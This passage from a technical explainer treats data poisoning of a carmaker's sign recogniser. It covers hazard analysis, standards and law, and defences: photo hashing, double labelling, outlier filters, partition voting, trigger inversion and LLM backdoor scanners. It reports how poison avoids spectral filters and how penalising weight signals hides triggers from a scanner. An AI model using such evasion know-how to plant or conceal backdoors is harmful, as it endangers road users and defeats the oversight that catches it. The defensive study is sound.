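*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, covers the analysis in more detail. It recommends FMEA, STPA, hazard and operability studies, and fault tree analysis. A hazard and operability study uses guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to find deviations, while fault tree analysis works backwards from a hazard to combinations of causes. The paper also takes nine properties from ISO/PAS 8800, including accuracy, completeness, independence,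 integrity and traceability.

Applying the guide word "wrong" to the carmaker's labels produces "stop sign labelled as a speed limit". An analyst could place this error under H-1 in a fault tree and show that harm also requires the mark on a real sign. The methods can therefore accommodate poisoning, but the paper's worked checks test for other problems. One requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated, and correctly rejects a set of 11,000 in which only 9,500 are annotated. Another rejects pictures in which more than 70% of a pedestrian is hidden. Checks of this kind would accept the 100 poisoned images, because they are complete and annotated, with the sign in plain view.

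Two of the properties come closer to covering a deliberate attack. Abbaspour and colleagues assess *integrity* by looking for controls against data corruption and processing errors, which a team could interpret to include tampering. *Independence* means that no information leaks between datasets, as it does when neighbouring video frames end up in both training and test data. Of the nine datasets, simulators, studies and tools they surveyed, only a study of such leakage gave explicit evidence of independence. The carmaker could extend independence to people by checking whether the same annotators labelled both sets.

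### Who owns the threat

Abbaspour and colleagues leave deliberate tampering to future research. They call for security frameworks that use access control and threat modelling to protect datasets from adversarial attacks and unauthorised changes.

ISO/PAS 8800 is slightly less clear on deliberate attacks. ISO says the document covers undesired behaviour due to insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and that its safety analysis focuses on insufficiencies. No heading in its table of contents mentions security or attacks. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, a trade article, claims that the document emphasises cybersecurity measures, so it may well contain some advice on attacks. But the stated scope gives a safety team little reason to consider an attacker.

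ISO/SAE 21434 covers items and components in production vehicles but excludes systems outside the vehicle, such as the back-end servers that run the carmaker's training pipeline. A TARA could still include poisoning, because the finished recogniser is a vehicle component and the standard has rules for sharing security work with suppliers. Companies can also choose to consider outside systems. But although the team might reasonably expect the security department to cover poisoning, an analyst might not follow the attack path back to the labelling firm.

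*The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (2025), an article from the automotive testing company HORIBA, already warns about data poisoning. A bigger problem than lack of awareness is that the safety and security teams can each do their own work properly and still miss the attack. The safety team might correctly write that 1% of labels are wrong by accident and that the recogniser tolerates this. The security team might correctly write that the labelling firm encrypts its files and protects people's privacy.

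If neither record includes poisoning, no one has to rate its feasibility or look for evidence that the labels haven't been deliberately falsified. No one has to reassess the threat when the carmaker changes labelling firms or retrains the model. If someone later finds a suspicious mark on a stop sign, the carmaker has no record linking it to the training data and may treat it as ordinary vandalism.

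PAS 11281, a British specification from 2018, is intended to connect safety and security work. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), it gives recommendations for managing security risks that could compromise safety, including risks in the supply chain. The carmaker could apply this approach by giving the poisoning entry one owner and using H-1 as the harm in both records. The safety team would supply the severity, and the security team would supply the feasibility.

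### What the law requires

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act names data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how they behave. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. The first requirement might not cover an annotator who poisons labels, since annotators are authorised to edit them, but the requirement on training data is not limited to unauthorised third parties.

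Article 10 requires providers to manage where data comes from and how people label and clean it. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The article doesn't mention attackers, but its duties still help because a provider who documents the origin of each image has a better chance of tracing a poisoned one.

These duties apply later than lawmakers originally planned. The *National Law Review* reported that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

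The second date does not apply to the carmaker's recogniser, because Articles 10 and 15 of the Act don't bind vehicle makers directly. Instead, the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles. The carmaker's more immediate duty comes from UN Regulation No. 155, which requires a cybersecurity management system and a vehicle-level risk assessment for approval, as Breier and Hou explain. The carmaker must also show how it manages risks from its suppliers, which can include a labelling firm.

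In its cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that past data can't be used to predict the likelihood of security incidents. It recommends rating *exploitability*, which is close to attack feasibility, alongside the safety analysis under ISO 14971. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning as a threat. Guidance isn't binding, but since 2023 US law has required makers of connected devices to show the FDA how they'll handle vulnerabilities. The FDA also lets makers agree some future changes with it in advance, including retraining. A device could then learn from new data without a new submission, so the agreed plan has to cover how the maker checks that data.

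Detailed technical standards have taken longer. At the end of 2025, ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, was still a draft, as were the European standards on cybersecurity and dataset quality that are meant to support the AI Act. The delay to the European standards was a main reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. Once the Commission accepts one of these European standards and publishes a reference to it, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A company that wants to rely on any of these standards should first check that it is final and, for a European one, that the Commission has published the reference.

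## Mitigations, their evidence and the completed hazard log entry

The attack at the labelling firm has a risk value of 5 out of 5, so the carmaker needs to address it. It can write each mitigation as a safety constraint, as it did in its STPA, and record how the measure works, what evidence supports it and what can still get past it.

The choice of measures depends on what a company has access to. Li and colleagues sort defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. Removing suspicious samples before training requires access to the training data, and changing how the model learns requires control of the training. Inspecting a finished model requires access to its internals and a small set of clean data. The carmaker can do all three because it trains its own recogniser, whereas a company that buys a finished recogniser can usually only inspect it.

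### Keeping the photos and taking back only the labels

The carmaker can compute a cryptographic hash of each photo before sending it to the labelling firm, and compare it with the hash of the returned file. All 100 poisoned photos would fail this check because the attacker added the mark after the carmaker sent them out. Photos that the labelling software had only re-saved would fail too, so a simpler rule is to keep the original photos and accept only the labels back from the firm. The mark then never reaches the training set. The carmaker should still compare the returned photos with the originals to detect attempted poisoning.

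A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed. For the public dataset, this means the carmaker has the file the maintainers published, but a contributor may have poisoned that file before publication.

The attacker can still change labels. Checking a sample will probably miss most of the false ones, so the carmaker could pay a second company to label all 100,000 photos independently, which would roughly double the labelling bill. If each company gets about 1% wrong by accident, they will disagree on roughly 2,000 photos, plus the 100 the attacker mislabelled. Honest annotators seldom confuse a stop sign with a speed limit, so reviewers should find the poisoned photos quickly if they start with those that one company labelled as a stop sign and the other as a speed limit.

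The two measures work well together. Clean-label poison would pass the checking firm, but the methods described earlier need altered pixels, which the labelling firm can no longer supply. An attacker at the labelling firm would need an accomplice at the checking firm, or a mark that already appears on enough real signs.

Provenance records are most useful once someone suspects an attack. OWASP recommends storing a hash of each dataset version and recording where the data came from, how people processed it, and who had access to it. If one annotator's account returned the altered images, the carmaker can recheck everything from that account instead of the whole dataset. OWASP also warns that these records block nothing until a company builds a check that uses them, and that suppliers may make false or incomplete claims. If employees share passwords, the account name on a record is little help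 in identifying who labelled an image.

For controls inside the company, OWASP recommends separate storage areas with restricted access, and logs that show suspicious changes, such as edits outside office hours. The carmaker could also stop anyone who edits a batch from admitting it to the training data, although a data engineer with administrator rights might get around that rule.

### Filtering live traffic before learning from it

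Drivers' corrections have no originals to compare them with. *WAPP* (2026), a paper from researchers at the Egyptian security company Cyshield and a branch of Coventry University, tests a filter for a similar problem. WAPP is a web application firewall, which blocks dangerous requests to a website. It learns from live traffic what each form field normally contains and blocks anything else, so an attacker who sends malicious requests during the learning period can make them look normal.

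On one username field, a rule learned from clean traffic blocked all ten test attacks. Without a filter, poisoning 0.2% of the training requests made the rule let through about one attack in six. It let through half at 0.5% and all ten at 1%. The training set had 990 clean requests, so these shares are about two, five and ten poisoned requests.

The filter uses seven trust signals. It can discard requests that the existing firewall has flagged or that the website did not answer successfully. It can also require at least 50 observations, from at least 50 IP addresses, over at least 12 hours, and limit the number from any one address. The most effective signal allows a special character, such as a quotation mark, only if at least 90% of the observed values contain it.

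In a test with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records, using all seven signals together raised the researchers' resilience score from 53% to 90%. The score combines the share of attacks that get through with the share of learned rules that accept at least one attack. Forty of the 116 poisoned records still passed the checks on individual records, but the other signals limited their effect on the rules. An attacker who used 60 addresses for more than 12 hours to satisfy two of the thresholds also failed, though the researchers don't claim that every adaptive attacker would fail.

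The filter blocked 2.2% of legitimate requests in the main test, but in other tests its default settings blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in a free-text field. All the tests used controlled applications, not production traffic.

The carmaker could use similar thresholds for drivers' corrections, accepting one only after many unrelated cars have reported the same sign on different days. It shouldn't expect the same 90%, because WAPP's strongest signal relies on rules that list permitted characters, and nobody can write such a list for the features inside a neural network. A strict filter might also throw out rare but genuine photos that the recogniser needs.

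### Looking for outliers during training

If poison gets past these checks, the carmaker can look for it in what the network learns. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from the fact that the images with a poisoned label form two groups. Here, most images labelled "speed limit" show speed limits and 100 show marked stop signs. A trained network tends to separate the groups in its internal features, because the mark is such a strong clue to the label. The filter gives each image a score:

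$$s_i = \big((\phi(x_i)-\bar{\phi})\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $\phi(x_i)$ is the list of features for image $i$, $\bar{\phi}$ is the average for all images with the same label, and $v$ is the direction in which those features vary most. The team removes the images with the highest scores and trains again.

Later attacks avoid this separation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on correctly labelled poison. The researchers specified the poisoned class and let the filter flag 135 images in a set of 800, of which 100 were poisoned. For most class pairs tested, it found none of the poisoned images, although a random choice would have caught about 17. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) then designed poison specifically to suppress the separation, with a negligible loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The filter might well detect the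 attack on the carmaker, which uses a crude method, but failing to find poison would be only weak evidence that the data is clean.

### Fifty models and a vote

Partition aggregation doesn't need to find the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how many votes it can change:

1. A fixed rule puts each training image into one of, say, 50 groups, using only the content of that image.
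2. The carmaker trains a separate model on each group.
3. All 50 models classify a new image, and the class with the most votes wins.

An inserted image goes into one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 38 models vote "stop sign", 10 vote "speed limit" and two vote for other signs. At worst, each poisoned image moves one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by two. After 13 insertions the vote is still 25 to 23. A fourteenth could make it 24 to 24, and the result would then depend on the rule for ties. The number of changes that can't affect the answer is

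$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With $t=1$, this gives 27/2, rounded down to 13.

The guarantee doesn't cover the carmaker's 100 images, since even a unanimous vote of 50 models is guaranteed against at most 25 changes. An altered image counts as two changes, because the attacker in effect removes one image and inserts another, possibly in a different group. The guarantee for the 38-to-10 vote therefore covers only six altered images.

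Using more models can strengthen the guarantee, but each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on a German traffic-sign dataset with 39,209 training images. With 50 models, at least half of the test images had a guarantee against 20 changes, and the vote was correct on 89.20% of clean images. With 100 models, that guarantee fell to 4 changes and accuracy fell to 55.90%. Running 50 networks in a car would also take about 50 times the computing power of running one.

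The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, as is the case for the labelling firm once the carmaker uses its own photos. All the models can then share features learned from the unlabelled photos, and only the labels are split into groups. On the German signs, 400 models gave at least half of the test images a guarantee against 176 false labels, with a clean accuracy of 95.80%. With 200 models, the guarantee was against 99 false labels, one short of the carmaker's 100. The models differ only in a small final layer, so 400 votes don't require 400 full networks. The other half of the images may have a weaker guarantee or none, and 95.80% is below the 98% assumed for the carmaker's recogniser.

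The guarantee means only that poison hasn't changed the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that protection against backdoors also assumes the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. A large sticker on a stop sign sometimes fools such models.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample to train several models, but such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs *n* clean samples to classify an input correctly, the number of poisoned samples that a training set of *N* samples can tolerate is at most roughly proportional to *N*/*n*. If so, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and models that learn from fewer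 examples would help more than a better voting scheme.

### Scanning the finished model

An ordinary malware scanner looks for harmful code that runs when someone opens a model file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such code from a learned backdoor, which contains none. A scanner has to examine the model's behaviour or weights to find a learned backdoor.

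*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches after several years of US government-funded tests. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the parameters, is fast but much weaker on large, complex models. *Trigger inversion*, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach, but it needs far more computation. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, so a result for one kind of model is weak evidence about another.

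For the sign recogniser, a trigger-inversion program would search for the smallest patch that, when added to clean photos of stop signs, makes the model report something else for nearly all of them. If the recogniser has 50 classes, there are 2,450 ways to turn one class into another. H-1 narrows the search to the 49 that start from a stop sign.

A successful patch doesn't prove that someone attacked the model. Reese and colleagues found that models also develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. The trojan's origin matters mainly to the carmaker's investigation, because a trojan that makes cars miss stop signs needs fixing whether or not anyone planted it.

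Some of the best recent results come from language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's goal. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poison:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of them repeat poisoned training examples.
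2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable output.

The scanner may not need the whole trigger. In one small model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the malicious output was insecure code, which is more varied, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

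Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* lists the scanner's focus on fixed triggers as a limitation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 sampled outputs related to it. The experiment used simpler sampling to test the leak that the scanner depends on, but did not test the complete scanner. When they already knew what the backdoor did, Qin, Hua and colleagues could reconstruct such triggers in toy examples but not in more realistic settings.

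*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, and looks for words on which the changes act unusually strongly. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models of about 360 million parameters each. Khilar then attacked the method by penalising this pattern during poisoning. The method no longer identified the trigger in any of the models poisoned this way, and the backdoor still worked every time.

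Neither scanner would work directly on the sign recogniser, which doesn't generate text that could leak its training examples and has no vocabulary to rank. Trigger inversion is the carmaker's best option, but the carmaker should first plant backdoors in copies of its own recogniser and measure how many the scan finds.

A detector could also check inputs while the model is in use, but false alarms add up quickly. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector for one type of text generator flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of harmless prompts on clean models, with a threshold chosen to allow about 5%. At a rate of 5.2%, a fleet that reads 5 million signs a day would produce 260,000 false alarms daily in order to find perhaps five marked stop signs.

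### Removing a backdoor

A carmaker that finds a backdoor may be unable to remove it. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem, and warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. In one of Khilar's tests, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight that the method reads was restored to its original value. In the BadNets experiment, further training on clean photos weakened the traffic-sign backdoor but didn't remove it. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a more targeted form of retraining that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, though the evidence is limited to the models tested.

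The most dependable remedy is to delete the poisoned images and train a new recogniser without reusing any of the old weights. Once the mark is known, the carmaker can search the training photos for it and then test the new recogniser on marked signs.

Until the new recogniser is ready, the carmaker can go back to an earlier one. OWASP recommends keeping checksums of approved weights and using deployment tools that can roll back a release. A trusted snapshot should include the training data, code and settings as well as the model, and it must predate the poisoning. If the attacker started 14 months ago and the carmaker keeps only 12 monthly snapshots, every snapshot may contain the backdoor. An old recogniser may also misread signs introduced after it was trained.

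### When the map shares the poison

Reese and colleagues advise combining several safeguards, because none is sufficient alone. For the carmaker, the most valuable safeguard may be outside the recogniser. If the car also has a map of stop signs, it can stop when either the recogniser or the map indicates one. This prevents H-1 at a mapped junction even if nobody finds the backdoor. However, the car will sometimes stop needlessly where a sign is gone but the map still shows it.

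Suppose the attacker marks 50 stop signs, and five of the fleet's cars pass each sign every day. Without a map or an attentive driver, the cars miss the sign on all 250 daily passes. With a map that lacks 1% of stop signs, and an attacker who doesn't know which, they miss it on an average of 2.5 passes a day.

This calculation assumes that the map and the recogniser fail independently. They don't if the map supplier uses the recogniser's readings to update its map, because the first cars to misread a marked sign could also remove it from the map. If a tenth of the map comes from these readings, the expected number of missed signs rises to about 27 a day, nearly all in that tenth. Another company's map can have the same flaw if that company used the same public dataset or labelling firm.

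*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models. Some chatbots use a small draft model to suggest the next words, which a larger model accepts or rejects. SpecGuard treats an unusually low acceptance rate as a sign that a trigger has changed the larger model's behaviour. With a clean draft model, it missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries in the main experiments. If both models have learned the same backdoor, the larger model accepts the draft model's malicious answer and the detector may miss it.

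The carmaker should therefore trace the map's data as carefully as its own and block automatic deletion of stop signs. Even an independent map has gaps that an attacker can look for, such as new junctions and temporary signs at roadworks. Radar that detects crossing traffic could still prevent a collision in these places, although the car would already have entered the junction.

Disagreements between the map and the recogniser are also useful for monitoring. If several cars report a disagreement at the same stop sign, someone can look at the photos and find the mark. This would come too late for some cars on the first night of an attack, but it could shorten the attack from months to a day or two.

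### The hazard log entry

Suppose the carmaker adopts these measures before release. It compares the returned photos with its originals and finds 100 that someone has altered, all from one annotator's account. It has every photo relabelled and trains a new recogniser from scratch on the originals.

The carmaker also runs two tests. Their results, like its other figures, are illustrative. In the first test, it plants 200 false stop-sign labels among those returned by the labelling firm, and the review of disagreements catches 196. In the second, it trains copies of the recogniser on different numbers of deliberately poisoned images. The backdoor works on most marked signs when there are 100 poisoned images but hardly works when there are five.

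| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-1: the vehicle enters a junction without stopping where it must stop. Leads to L-1, injury in a collision |
| Cause | Someone poisons training data so that the recogniser reports a speed limit for stop signs with a certain mark |
| Entry point | The labelling firm, at step 5 of the pipeline. The public dataset, company storage and drivers' corrections have separate entries |
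| Triggering condition | The car approaches a stop sign that bears the mark or something similar |
| Severity | S3 in ISO 26262 and 10 in the FMEA, because a side collision can kill |
| Safety integrity level | ASIL D, because cars meet stop signs on almost every trip (E4) and nobody may be ready to brake (C3) |
| Security risk before mitigation | 5 out of 5. An annotator already at the firm could change both photos and labels (11 points, high feasibility) |
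| Security risk after mitigation | 3 out of 5. The attacker now needs help at both firms, which the team expects to take up to six months (24 points, low feasibility) |
| FMEA action priority | High before and after. Detection improves from 10 to 5, but occurrence rises from 2 to 5 because an attack has happened |
| Owner | The head of data engineering. The safety team supplies the severity and the security team the feasibility |
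| Residual risk | A few false labels may pass the review, the two firms' staff may collude, or the mark may appear on a stop sign that the map lacks |
| Status | Mitigated. The safety board has accepted the residual risk for this release only |

The constraints from the STPA belong to the same entry. The carmaker has tightened SC-2 and SC-3 and added two more:

| Constraint | Evidence | Known gap |
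|---|---|---|
| SC-2: Train only on the carmaker's own copies of the photos, and compare every returned photo with the original | The comparison found 100 altered photos, which the carmaker excluded | Marks already on a sign when the camera photographed it |
| SC-3: The checking firm labels every photo, and outside reviewers settle every disagreement about a stop sign | The review caught 196 of 200 planted errors | Collusion between the firms |
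| SC-4: Finish all checks before admitting a batch | The software refused an unfinished test batch | A manager with the right to override it |
| SC-5: Never reject photos on an older recogniser's output alone | Every rejection in the log has a reviewer's reason | Reviewers who simply follow the recogniser |
| SC-6: The training program reads only admitted batches | It ignored a rejected batch left in its folder | An engineer who can edit the list of admitted batches |
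| SC-7: Stop if either the recogniser or the map shows a stop sign | On a test track, the car stopped at 60 of 60 marked signs that were on the map | Signs missing from the map, and maps built with the same recogniser |
| SC-8: Keep a complete snapshot of every release | A practice rollback restored the previous release | Poison older than the oldest snapshot |

The test of SC-3 suggests that about 2% of false labels get past the review. With 95% confidence, the rate is below 5%, so on average fewer than five of another 100 false labels should get past it. Five images hardly produced a backdoor in the carmaker's test, but a different mark might need fewer. An attacker who knows how the review works might also choose photos that it is bad at checking.

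The attack scores 24 points, one short of the "very low" feasibility rating that would reduce the risk value to 2. The team could reach that rating by scoring the attacker's window of opportunity one level harder, but it hasn't because it has no evidence of how difficult it would be to bribe someone at both firms.

The owner must reopen the entry if any of these things happens:

- The carmaker retrains the recogniser on new data or changes its starting weights.
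- Either labelling company changes owner, hires subcontractors or reports a security breach.
- A returned photo differs from its original, or one annotator's labels show an unusual pattern of errors.
- Several cars report that the recogniser and the map disagree at the same stop sign.
- The map supplier starts to use the recogniser's output or data from the same labelling firm.
- Researchers publish an attack on sign recognisers that needs fewer images or avoids these checks.

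A carmaker that retrains every month will reopen the entry every month. It can automate the photo comparison and the test of SC-6, but a person still has to decide whether the evidence from the previous recogniser applies to the new one.
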